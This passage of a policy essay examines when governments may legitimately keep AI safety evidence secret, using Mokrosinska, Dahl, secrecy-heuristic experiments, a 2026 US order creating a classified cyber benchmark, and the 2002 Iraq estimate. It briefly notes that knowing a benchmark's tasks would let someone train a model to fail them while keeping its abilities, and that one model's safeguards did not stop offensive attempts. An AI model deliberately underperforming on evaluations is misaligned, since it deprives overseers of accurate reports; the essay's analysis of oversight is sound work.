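To argue that withholding evidence is legitimate because it is necessary, a defender has to weigh security against accountability and self-government. People who care about accountability don't usually think a government may abandon it for a slight net benefit. The usual compromise is threshold deontology, the view that a principle holds until keeping it would cause grave enough harm, after which the right choice depends on the consequences.

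Mokrosinska argues that such a threshold won't stay fixed. Sooner or later, a threat will arise that nobody foresaw when setting it. Someone in government must then decide whether the principle still holds, and may conclude that dealing with the threat requires a lower threshold. That lower threshold becomes the starting point when the next unforeseen threat arises. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about law. He asks his readers to list every emergency that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one they missed. The government can say that this emergency is so pressing that it must suspend the list as well. Mokrosinska concludes that political authority rests on reasons that someone can state in advance, and that necessity can't provide them because it can always override any rule meant to limit it.

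Her examples show that this problem arises in practice. The British government vetoed the release of the Cabinet minutes using a power meant for exceptional cases. The Information Commissioner observed that if the veto kept being used in this way, disclosures of the most significant meetings would "by definition, always be the ones to attract the veto". France declared a state of emergency after the attack on the Bataclan theatre in 2015, and within two weeks the authorities were using the new powers to ban climate protests and put activists under house arrest. According to research she cites, members of the German parliament have taken the opposite view to hers, accepting secrecy for the intelligence services as legitimate so long as it was necessary and regulated by law. But many emergency laws specify who may declare an emergency more fully than what counts as one, which leaves the judgment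 with the executive.

The argument is weaker when applied to secrecy than to torture. Mokrosinska adapts it from Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, who hold that a state damages its ban on torture just by writing an exception into it, because torture ought not to be an option at all. Hardly anyone thinks of government secrecy that way. Thompson treats openness as one democratic value among several, and if he is right, a rule with exceptions doesn't corrupt it. Legal systems also manage some exceptions for necessity quite well. Criminal law lets people use force in self-defence, and the ban on assault has survived. But courts can examine a claim of self-defence in public afterwards, and secrecy tends to remove that check. Exceptions are probably most likely to expand where the official who claims necessity also controls the evidence for it.

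Mokrosinska borrows the idea of vindication from the philosopher David Owen for cases in which breaking the rules was the only way to avert a disaster. A justification is available before the act, whereas vindication comes afterwards, if the community doesn't, all things considered, regret what the official did, even though it was wrong. She accepts that the Manhattan Project, which was a deep secret, might be excusable in some such way, but she denies that this made it democratic.

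Vindication also rewards luck, since an official who hid a dangerous finding looks wiser if no attack follows. The public also has to find out what happened before it can decide whether to regret it. Mokrosinska leaves open how a community would deliver its verdict, but mentions pardons and public judgment after the event as possibilities. Tushnet's objection also applies to the short emergency hold on unforeseen AI findings proposed in the previous section, because a government could claim that even announcing the hold was too dangerous. No wording of the law can prevent this, but a government that hid the hold would be breaking the law and could no longer claim legal authority for it.

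### Dahl and the case for guardians

Many claims of necessity rest on an older idea, that people who know more should decide. The American political scientist Robert Dahl called this guardianship and used nuclear weapons as his test case in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought the United States had in practice handed decisions about these weapons to a small group, and that its citizens had never had real control over them.

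Dahl took seriously the case for guardianship, which he saw as the main rival to democracy since Plato. Passengers don't elect the person who flies their aircraft, and nobody thinks their dignity suffers. Governing is also a skill, and on a subject like nuclear strategy most voters lack the training and the time to acquire it. They may reasonably spend their time on other things. A mistake could kill millions of people, including children and foreigners who had no vote, and their interest in the best available decision may outweigh the voters' interest in making it. Democracies already give independent courts and central banks powers that voters can't directly overrule.

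Secrecy makes this case stronger. A citizen can in principle learn what an economist knows by studying, but the law bars anyone without clearance from learning what a cleared official knows. Sharing the evidence with the whole electorate would also be dangerous if it would help an attacker, as is plainly true of a few findings about AI, such as an exact method for getting past a safeguard.

Dahl answered that ruling well takes more than technical knowledge. A ruler must also understand which ends are worth pursuing and be disposed to pursue them, and expertise in warheads provides neither. Nearly every important decision involves trading one good against another under uncertainty. A specialist can help estimate how likely war is under a given policy, though the estimate may rest on untested assumptions, since no two countries have fought a full nuclear war. But that expertise doesn't qualify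 the specialist to decide for everyone else how much extra risk of war a country should run to protect an ally. Dahl also doubted that guardians would stay virtuous once they held power that nobody could take back.

He separated guardianship from delegation. Patients who follow a doctor's advice can still get another opinion, change doctors or refuse treatment, so they keep the final say that people under guardians have given up. When evidence is restricted, secrecy can turn delegation into guardianship without anyone intending it. Voters who don't know what their officials decided, or how earlier decisions turned out, have no record by which to judge them. They may still replace the government at the next election, but without knowing whether its decisions harmed them.

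Dahl's argument doesn't defeat every kind of expert rule. Whether a test was long enough to reveal a model's abilities is close to a purely technical question, and voting on it would be silly. His own remedies are also hard to apply to secret evidence. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he imagined a body of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for about a year and announce their views. Such a body would not need to read dangerous protocols to consider how much AI risk the country should accept. If it needed more detail, a government could give its members security clearances, but other voters would then have to trust another small group with secrets. Random selection would at least make the members less likely to share the outlook of a ministry or a company.

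### What voters can approve in advance

Together, these arguments allow voters to approve quite a lot in advance. Voters can approve narrow categories of secret, and they can also approve an institution, such as a body with the power to test models before release, as long as the law states what it may demand from companies, whom it must tell, and who can dismiss its head. Mokrosinska's argument is strongest for approving an institution. Once the body exists, its officials will choose which tests to run and which files to keep secret, and voters don't have to review every choice, just as they don't review every decision a food inspector makes.

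Content-independence is most convincing where people need a common rule and the choice among the options matters less, as with a tax deadline. It is less convincing for deciding how much risk to accept, where the choice matters much more. Suppose officials estimate that releasing a certain model would add a one-in-fifty chance each year of an attack that closes a rural hospital for a week, and that the model would save small firms a lot of money. Two voters could accept both estimates and still disagree. One thinks the savings clearly justify the risk, and the other objects because she lives forty miles from the next hospital. More testing wouldn't settle their disagreement, and cleared officials who know how the test worked have no better claim to settle it.

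Similarly, Mokrosinska observes that the American surveillance programme Edward Snowden revealed rested on assumptions about how dangerous the world was and how much privacy people should give up for safety. Reasonable citizens disagreed about both, but because the programme was secret, officials settled these political questions without public debate.

The voter near the hospital also shows why voters need to know more than the total amount of risk. A model's benefits may go mostly to its developer and to customers in cities, while the most likely victims are institutions with old software and no security staff. A national estimate would hide this. Even a voter who has agreed to the total may not have agreed to put so much of it on one group, and a majority that escapes the risk can't consent on behalf of the minority that bears it. Accepting the risk on fair terms might mean paying for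 the hospital's defences, but nobody can ask for that without knowing that hospitals are exposed.

Voters could deal with part of this by setting a limit in public, such as a ban on releasing any model that gives untrained people material help with a pathogen, and letting officials judge in private whether a test result crossed it. But tests of AI systems are too rough to support a precise number, so the limit would depend on words like "material", and an official who wanted to allow a release could decide that the help a model gave was not material. Publishing examples of results above and below the limit would reduce officials' discretion somewhat. The examples could be invented so that they contained nothing useful to an attacker.

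Advance approval also becomes outdated. A legislature that approves secrecy for a testing programme has some idea of what the models can do at the time. In the British tests described earlier, a newer version of Mythos Preview doubled its success rate on the simulated network attack within about a month. People who agreed to let officials manage a modest danger in secret have not agreed to let them manage a much larger one that way. It would make sense for the legislature to tie its approval to a described level of danger and require officials to return when models pass it. Officials could report only that models had passed that level.

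### Experiments on secrecy and acceptance

If voters trusted their officials and were content with the arrangement, a government might claim that they had consented in practice. But there is some evidence that secrecy itself produces part of this trust. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on how people judge foreign policy information. It proposes that people use a mental shortcut, or heuristic, of treating secrecy as a sign of quality.

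In the first experiment, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information. The others tested judgments of quality directly. In one, which Van Boven and Judd describe in The New York Times' *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about American intervention to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The government had since released both, so the experimenters could present the same document as secret or as public. Participants judged its information to be better when they thought it was secret. They also tended to think a decision was wiser when it was based on information labeled secret.

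The effect is fairly small, about half a point on a scale from 1 to 11. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports average ratings of 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information. The experiments concerned US foreign policy, so the same figure may not hold for a safety test of an AI model.

Richey's summary of the paper offers three explanations for why people treat secrecy as a sign of quality: secret information sometimes is better, people know from experience that secrets tend to be interesting, and governments behave as though their secrets were valuable. A voter who knows nothing else about a document may therefore be right to take the "secret" label as a weak sign of quality. But the government chooses the label, so if marking a report secret makes people think better of it, an official can gain trust without improving the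 report.

Secrecy can also lower approval. *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, a survey experiment in a representative German panel, found that people supported a policy less when the negotiations behind it had not been transparent. The background was the public argument over two trade agreements, TTIP and CETA. The two results are compatible, because people may think that secret information is good and still resent a deal that others made without them. Secrecy could therefore make a government's evidence on AI more credible while reducing support for its decision.

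Partial disclosure gives officials more room to shape opinion. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) used two survey experiments on nationally representative samples and found that when unnamed officials reveal selected secrets about the use of military force, public support can increase because people infer that the policy will succeed. An anonymous remark that a model "did better than expected" in classified tests might have a similar effect. Voters would hear that reassuring evidence exists but could not see what the official had left out.

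Research on openness suggests that explanation is the more useful thing to offer. In the working paper *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) separate full openness, where people can watch the decision being made, from openness about reasons, where officials decide in private and explain themselves afterwards. Careful explanations after a closed meeting could significantly raise people's willingness to accept how the decision was made. Full openness did better only when people saw a nearly ideal debate, with respectful and rational argument. The journal version, *When does transparency generate legitimacy?*, used vignettes, which are short invented stories that differ in one detail from reader to reader. These described representatives making decisions in schools, and the study measured whether readers accepted the procedure.

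This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to combine secrecy with public reasons, but a school is very different from a classified pathogen test. Parents can see the school and talk to the teachers, so they can partly check the reasons they hear for themselves. The subject of the decision also seems to matter. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, De Fine Licht (2014) argues that transparency does less for acceptance when a policy trades off human life or well-being against something else. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2014), she adds that transparency can still raise perceived legitimacy in some difficult decisions.

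Decisions about dangerous AI often involve such trades. A government that cared only about acceptance would therefore have a reason to talk openly about easy decisions and hide the ones in which it traded some people's safety for economic growth, which are the decisions voters have the strongest claim to hear about. So acceptance is a bad goal for a disclosure policy, even if an open government will usually hope for some.

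Trust that comes from secrecy is weak evidence of consent for a related reason. A person's agreement counts because it is a response to what they are agreeing to. If the secret label adds to their confidence, part of their approval comes from the arrangement they are supposed to be judging. The experiments suggest that this part would disappear on publication, since participants rated the same papers lower when they believed them to be public. An official who uses today's trust to predict what fully informed voters would say will tend to overestimate their agreement, which is another reason to be wary of hypothetical consent.

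### Polls and the right to rule

Polls in 2026 show little trust to rely on. Nearly two-thirds of Americans in the CBS News report doubt government policy on AI, probably for quite different reasons. Some may expect the government to do too little or to favour large companies, and others may think it incompetent. They would want different things done about restricted evidence, and some might want more secrecy.

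What a poll can show depends on how its questions are worded. "Do you trust the government to handle AI?" measures a general mood. "Should the government be allowed to keep instructions for making a pathogen secret, if an independent judge has checked the file?" concerns a particular category of information and a safeguard, and people who answered no to the first question could easily answer yes to this one. A question about risk would have to name the danger, the benefit and the people exposed, and respondents can't answer it sensibly if the government has hidden all three. Even a perfectly worded poll only records opinions, which respondents haven't had to defend and officials don't have to follow.

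A government can have the right to rule without public acceptance. A legislature might debate a narrow secrecy law for months, pass it by a clear majority, provide for independent review, and still find that most people dislike it. The law would have democratic authorization, and its opponents could campaign to repeal it. Another government might keep its whole testing programme a deep secret and enjoy very high public confidence on AI because nothing had visibly gone wrong, even though its voters had not agreed to any of it.

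## The unpublished US framework for frontier models, measured against the test

The United States reviews its most capable AI models under an arrangement that falls between those two cases. The executive order behind it is public, but Congress never voted on the arrangement, and the administration has withheld both the tests and the document that explains how reviews work.

### The order of June 2

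President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of computer networks, and only Section 3 deals with reviewing models. In the Federal Register text, that section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. This one also determines the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.

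Under the text, "[s]uch a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" after consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and others. Grammatically, "determination" refers to the choice of threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as also covering the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. On either reading, the director has to consult the other officials but can decide without their agreement. The NSA spies on foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it has its own uses for a model that can break into networks.

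Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model meets the designation. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", who get it early so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer can also help the government choose those partners. Press accounts often say the 30 days come before public release, but under the order they come before the earlier release to partners.

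Section 3 says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and a later clause says the order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government. Trump cited the Constitution and "the laws of the United States" as his authority without naming a statute. The order does not require officials to publish the framework, report to Congress, eventually end the secrecy or let an outside body check their work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model" and relies on money that Congress had already appropriated for other purposes.

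### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI, the government's testing unit, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. About a week after Trump signed the order, the Hindustan Times reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented it. White House officials had also made CAISI take down an announcement of testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but her reply didn't explain the halt.

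That May 5 announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports that CAISI had "completed" more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's own list of the unit's news, however, shows only a handful of model evaluations, including two joint pre-release tests with the British institute and reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Apparently, CAISI was already withholding most of its findings before anyone in the White House intervened, so the halt removed less information from public view than the figure suggests.

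CAISI kept publishing some work, although Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), from November, describes it as having stopped publishing its research. NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17. Later entries on its list include a report on the next version, GLM-5.3, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. A copy of the list from late November shows no evaluation of an American model after June.

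The published reports on Chinese models can be quite frank. NIST evaluated the Chinese model Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute and published the model's success rate on a named test of turning a software vulnerability into a working attack. NIST also reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Officials evidently think they can publish some findings about dangerous cyber abilities without helping attackers too much.

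A reasonable explanation for treating the two countries' models differently is that attackers can test a Chinese model themselves if anyone can download it, whereas the American reviews often involve unreleased models. That justifies withholding findings about an American model until its release, but not afterwards. The British institute's report on Mythos Preview shows that a government can publish a fairly detailed result about an American model. Without a stated rule, outsiders may suspect that officials publish findings that embarrass a rival and withhold those that embarrass a company at home.

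By October CAISI had been renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists among the center's duties to "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and to assess both American and adversaries' systems. But the duties do not include publishing the unclassified work, so it can remain unpublished.

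The White House was also developing closer ties to the unit. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters dispatch from October 12, describes a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. An official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The commerce secretary had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the unit six months earlier, which would be well before the order. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House connection was informal. The unit had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

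Critics of the change told the agency that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit prominence and money, and both may be right. The informal reporting line is a problem either way, because legislators may not know whom to summon about a suppressed report, and the Commerce Department would have to answer for decisions that somebody else may have made.

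### The framework and its readers

The administration met the August 1 deadline. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

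The next day officials went over the finished document with industry staff. According to three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, the White House did not plan to release it and only participating companies would receive the details. Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the industry, had staff in the meetings. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites earlier reporting that smaller companies and open-source developers were mostly absent. Axios could not determine who the trusted partners would be or whether any foreign government would qualify, and the White House declined to comment.

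On September 9, more than 25 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), was signed by groups on the right, including Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and on the left, including Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress. By then the reviews had begun. The public learned of one because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. He said that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", CBS News reported.

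The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that Cairncross's office had refused to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

In December the White House published some terms for a separate voluntary accord from September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and six companies set under that accord. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and "aim to have" a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. These terms concern the companies' control of their own models and leave the government's review as closed as before. At the same meeting, the participants repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies bearing on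 cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but voters have to take the government's word for it, and they have very little public record on AI by which to judge the government's reliability.

### Secret facts and unpublished rules

The classified benchmark consists mostly of facts about which tasks the NSA sets, how it scores them and how well each model did. The framework, by contrast, consists mostly of rules about how a developer submits a model, how officials must protect it, what they may use it for and how they choose partners. Democracies have usually found secret facts much easier to justify than secret law, meaning unpublished rules or legal interpretations that govern conduct. Citizens can obey and criticise a law against espionage without seeing the files it protects, but they cannot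 obey or criticise a law that is kept from them.

Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the September letter with Americans for Responsible Innovation, made this kind of argument to CBS News, saying that people are entitled to know how the government interprets the law in this area. The framework is closer to the conditions of a public tender than to secret law, since a developer can refuse to take part and the order disclaims any licensing power. Governments publish tender conditions even though nobody has to bid, because the conditions bind the officials who choose among the bidders and affect the firms that lose. A bank or hospital that doesn't become a trusted partner has a similar interest in knowing how the government selected the others.

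The threshold is harder to classify. It comes from the benchmark, but it works as a rule because it determines which models the arrangement covers. In the invented pathogen case, ministers could publish a definition in words and keep the exact passing score secret. The order publishes neither and refers only to "advanced cyber capabilities", which could mean anything from finding a single flaw in a web browser to taking over a corporate network unaided.

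Mokrosinska's defence of hidden rules would allow a threshold that only officials and developers know, since it guides them. The order does not quite meet even this standard. It has officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and Hickok suspects that people who build the models but lack security clearance may never learn how the government measures those models.

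The framework is unclassified, which is less reassuring than it sounds because officials can decline to publish an unclassified document without following the rules for classification. Those rules normally require them to act under a recognised power, mark the document and observe limits on how long the marking lasts. The framework may therefore be subject to fewer procedural requirements than the more sensitive material it covers.

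### The checklist applied

The halt to CAISI's reports needs its own column here, because officials imposed it by a separate instruction that the order doesn't contain.

| Question | Classified benchmark | Unpublished framework | Halt to reports on American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do voters know that the secret exists? | Yes, from the order, but with no count of reviews | Yes, from the order and an official's confirmation | Only from press reports |
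| Who authorized it? | The president, in a public order | No named official | Cairncross and others, according to unnamed sources |
| Is the reason public? | Only national security in general | No | Implementation of the order, according to unnamed sources |
| Is the scope stated? | Partly: cyber capabilities | No | No |
| Does it end? | No date or event in the order | No date or event | The apparent end point has passed |
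| Who reviews it? | Nobody outside the executive, under the order | Nobody outside the executive, under the order | No reviewer announced |

The benchmark does best on the test, and the administration deserves some credit for that. The NSA could have built it as a deep secret, without telling anyone it existed. Because Trump announced it in a published order, journalists, campaigners and members of Congress could start objecting within days. This is roughly what Thompson wanted second-order publicity to achieve.

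But voters can know about the programme without knowing about any particular finding. An alarming result on the benchmark could stay a deep secret even if the developer released the model. Publishing a yearly count of models reviewed, models above the threshold, and models released despite being above it would fix much of this problem.

A defender of the order can argue that it was authorized because voters elected the president, presidents have long controlled classified information, and agencies don't need a new law to accept help from willing companies. This is a decent argument that the arrangement is legal, but a weaker one that voters have agreed to it. In a legislature, the minority can make the government defend a secrecy rule clause by clause before the vote, but an executive order skips that stage. Trump also publicly authorized secrecy only for the classified benchmark. Nothing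 in his order makes the framework secret.

Voters get the least help in understanding why the benchmark is classified. The order's opening section refers to "new national security considerations" but never connects them to the classification. The best public explanation comes from Hickok, a critic, who grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Officials could have given this explanation themselves without harming security.

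The reason for the CAISI halt at least implied that it would end. If publication had to stop "while" officials implemented the order, it should have been able to resume in August, when they finished the framework. Nearly four months later, NIST's list still had no new evaluation of an American model. Implementation may be taking longer than the deadline suggested, or officials may now have another reason, but they have announced neither. Temporary secrecy has this weakness when only the people keeping the secret can declare the event that ends it.

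Hickok says an ordinary review process would have included unclassified summaries for Congress, a role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, and access through freedom-of-information requests. She overstates the order's effect on these requests, since it doesn't exempt anything from the information laws, and a nonprofit went to court under them. Senators have also written to ask about the halt. But outsiders have to know about these powers, pay to use them and sometimes fight over them. A duty to report would put the burden on the officials instead.

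### What the defence can and cannot justify

The argument about adversaries is sound for the benchmark's tasks and scores. Someone who knew exactly which attacks the NSA tests for could train a model to fail those tests and keep its other abilities, or look for weaknesses that the tests miss. The argument also applies to part of the framework. The government may hold a copy of an unreleased model, or privileged access to it, for 30 days. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal such a model, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating such material in federal systems makes them a target. Officials have good reason to hide where they keep it and how they guard it.

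The critics mostly accept this. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies concede that the government may withhold "some portions" and ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. Their list is a bit too broad, since "operational details" could include security arrangements that ought to stay secret. An article from the libertarian Cato Institute has a better proposal, which is to place specific restrictions on information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The article finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. The administration has not publicly responded to that proposal.

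Banking provides a useful precedent. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* quotes a statement by Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, arguing that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation and that savers need to know their bank meets strong standards. American bank regulators keep a good deal secret, including the ratings their examiners give to individual banks, partly because a bad rating could start a run. But they publish the rules that banks must follow. That precedent supports publishing the framework while keeping each model's score confidential.

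Defenders can also argue that secrecy matters less because participation is voluntary, so no developer has to obey hidden rules. But other people depend on the review without having chosen it, such as the managers of a rural hospital who assume that the government has examined a model before criminals get hold of it. Because the review is voluntary, they also need to know whether the developer took part. The Congressional Research Service identifies gaps in coverage if major companies decline, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short, and voters can't check for any of these.

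The arrangement also may not stay voluntary. The Cato Institute worries that it could become as prescriptive as a licence, and the coalition sees early access as a power to deny or restrict models for everyone else. The order's wording plainly contradicts both concerns. But the government had already forced Anthropic to suspend its frontier models under export-control law, and developers who remember that may find an invitation from the NSA hard to refuse. If companies start treating the framework as compulsory, outsiders will have trouble noticing because they don't know its terms.

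The critics also worry about competition between developers. The largest companies commented on a draft, while a small firm planning a release has to guess whether the government will consider its model covered. Stan sees this as an advantage for the incumbents, and the coalition fears regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that oversees it. The harm may be smaller than they suggest. Semafor relays a report that the vetting would apply only to top-tier American products and exempt cheaper software, which would leave out most small developers. But that report also relies on unnamed sources, and the government could settle the question by publishing one paragraph on the framework's scope. The framework also hardly seems a closely guarded national secret when several competing companies have read it and members of Congress, who are drafting AI legislation, have had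 to ask for it.

The Cato Institute's main complaint is that secrecy defeats the purpose of a review, which is to build public trust by having someone other than the developer check its claims. It says people will suspect favouritism when the government approves a model and a grudge when it blocks one. They may, but if the secrecy heuristic holds for AI, a vague announcement that Astra had been through a classified review could reassure many people. The order's purpose is also cybersecurity, not public reassurance. The article's stronger point is that independent scholars cannot verify the process, which would be a fault even if every American trusted it.

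The most interesting defence comes from a Semafor columnist, who argues that critics are wrong to fear a cover-up because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He says that nobody knows how to certify a language model as safe, and that private companies understand the problem better than the government does. He compares the situation to aviation in the 1920s, when safety rules lagged behind the aircraft. He thinks the framework's real use is to give the government early knowledge of what is coming, which could be valuable for cyber attack and defence and which it would want to keep private anyway.

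The two halves of this argument support different conclusions. If the framework is still thin, publishing it would reveal little to an adversary, and voters would learn that the government cannot yet tell whether a model is safe, which they would want to know before relying on a review. If the real purpose is a head start in offensive cyber operations, the government may have much more to hide, but it has also told voters about a different policy. Section 3 of the order describes early access as a way to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. Under Gutmann and Thompson's rule, the government could keep secret only the details of an offensive programme. The columnist is speculating about motives, and the published order can neither confirm nor refute him.

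Immature tests also gain the most from outside criticism. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older methods check only whether the agent made the right booking, so they miss serious mistakes it made along the way. An outside researcher could spot a flaw like that from a general description of the method, without seeing any classified tasks. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, only the officials who designed it and the companies whose models pass it are in a position to find it.

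## Accountability through cleared legislators and officials

Members of Congress could look for such flaws too. They can see classified material that voters can't, and defenders of secrecy often offer this as a substitute for public scrutiny, since voters at least elect the legislators who review it. Its value as a substitute depends on what legislators can do with the evidence they see.

### Information, debate and consequences

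In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, divides accountability into three stages. An agency or other actor first informs a forum about its conduct. The two then debate the actor's reasons, and finally the forum passes a judgment that may have consequences.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies these three conditions to existing arrangements for governing AI. Rost judges that the US Food and Drug Administration meets all three when it regulates medical devices that use AI. It publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of adverse events, its advisory committees meet in public, and it can recall a device. The software that some American courts use to predict reoffending does worse, because the vendor treats its method as a trade secret and there is no system for investigating errors. Rost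 was the only rater. But the FDA also handles a lot of confidential commercial data, which suggests that an agency can protect sensitive evidence and still answer for its decisions in public.

A classified briefing helps most with the information stage of accountability. Members of Congress get access to secrets through their office, without a background check. They usually hear or read the material in a guarded room, with their phones left outside, and can't take their notes with them. A member may learn far more about a danger this way than any voter can but, like any outside reviewer, depends on the executive to hand over the material.

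Secrecy can limit debate even among legislators cleared to see the evidence. In July 2003, after a briefing on a secret warrantless surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and that, because he couldn't consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter under seal, and the public saw it only after The New York Times exposed the programme more than two years later.

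Since 2021, each senator has been able to have one personal aide cleared for the most sensitive intelligence. This helps somewhat, but one aide can't cover everything and is unlikely to know how to test a language model. The people who do know mostly work for companies, universities and nonprofits, and many have no clearance. A senator who suspects that a classified benchmark measures the wrong thing can't describe it to an uncleared computer scientist to find out.

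Congress has some strong powers that work in private. A committee can cut an agency's funding, hold up a nomination or write a restriction into law. But much of a legislature's influence comes from the threat of public embarrassment, and secrecy removes that threat. A member who opposes a policy because of classified evidence also has to give voters a different reason or give no reason.

Bovens describes democratic government as a chain of delegation in which voters give power to representatives, who give it to ministers, who give it to officials, and accountability runs back along the same chain. In closed oversight, a good committee can hold officials accountable to Congress, but voters can't hold Congress accountable for that oversight because they don't know whether their senator asked searching questions or even paid attention to the briefing. Bovens also gives accountability purposes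 other than popular control, including preventing abuse of power and helping governments learn from mistakes, and closed oversight can serve both of those reasonably well.

Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information, and if the president objects, the full Senate can decide whether to release it. Senators have been very reluctant to use this power.

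### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002 President George W. Bush was seeking authority to invade Iraq. Democratic senators on the Intelligence Committee found that the intelligence agencies had not written a national intelligence estimate, their formal joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The senators asked for one, and about three weeks later, at the start of October, the agencies delivered a classified document of more than 90 pages. On October 4 the Central Intelligence Agency released an unclassified white paper on the same subject, about a quarter as long. Congress voted on the authorization a week later.

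The two documents reached similar conclusions, but the white paper left out much of the doubt.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Banned weapons programmes | "We judge that Iraq has continued" them | "Iraq has continued" them |
| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons, but the agencies had "little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons", without the warning |
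| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them to enrich uranium; the Energy Department thought they were probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists disagreed, with no agency named |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disputed that Iraq was developing them mainly to deliver chemical or biological weapons | No mention of the dispute |

The State Department's intelligence bureau also wrote a long dissent to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The white paper said only that "most analysts" thought Iraq was doing so. The missing names mattered most in the case of the tubes, because the Energy Department employed the government's leading experts on uranium centrifuges. The Air Force, similarly, knew more about drones than the agencies it disagreed with. A voter who read that "some" specialists had doubts could not tell that these included the people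 best placed to judge.

Few legislators read the full estimate. In April 2004 The Washington Post reported that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past its five-page summary, according to the aides who guarded the copies. More than six senators later said they had read it, so the number is uncertain. Even the summary contained the main dissents, so anyone who read it knew more than the public did, but the detailed technical argument about the tubes came later in the document.

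Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the committee, did read it. He wrote in 2005 that he was disturbed that the white paper made an unqualified case and omitted the dissents. Before the vote, he and others pressed the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, to declassify more. Tenet released a judgment that Iraq appeared for the time being to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, but might become less cautious if it expected an American attack. This was useful to opponents of the war, but it came only days before the vote and concerned Iraq's intentions, while the disagreements about its weapons stayed mostly hidden. The House approved the war resolution 296 to 133, and the Senate approved it 77 to 23.

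Graham voted against, as did Senator Dick Durbin, another member of the committee. Durbin told the Senate in 2007 that he had heard things in closed session that didn't match what the administration was saying in public, but that his oath of secrecy had kept him from saying so. His constituents could see his vote in 2002, but not this reason for it.

After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. In July 2004, after an investigation of about a year, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the estimate's major judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or had no support in it. It found that the agencies had also failed to explain their uncertainties to policymakers, and that removing the caveats from the white paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

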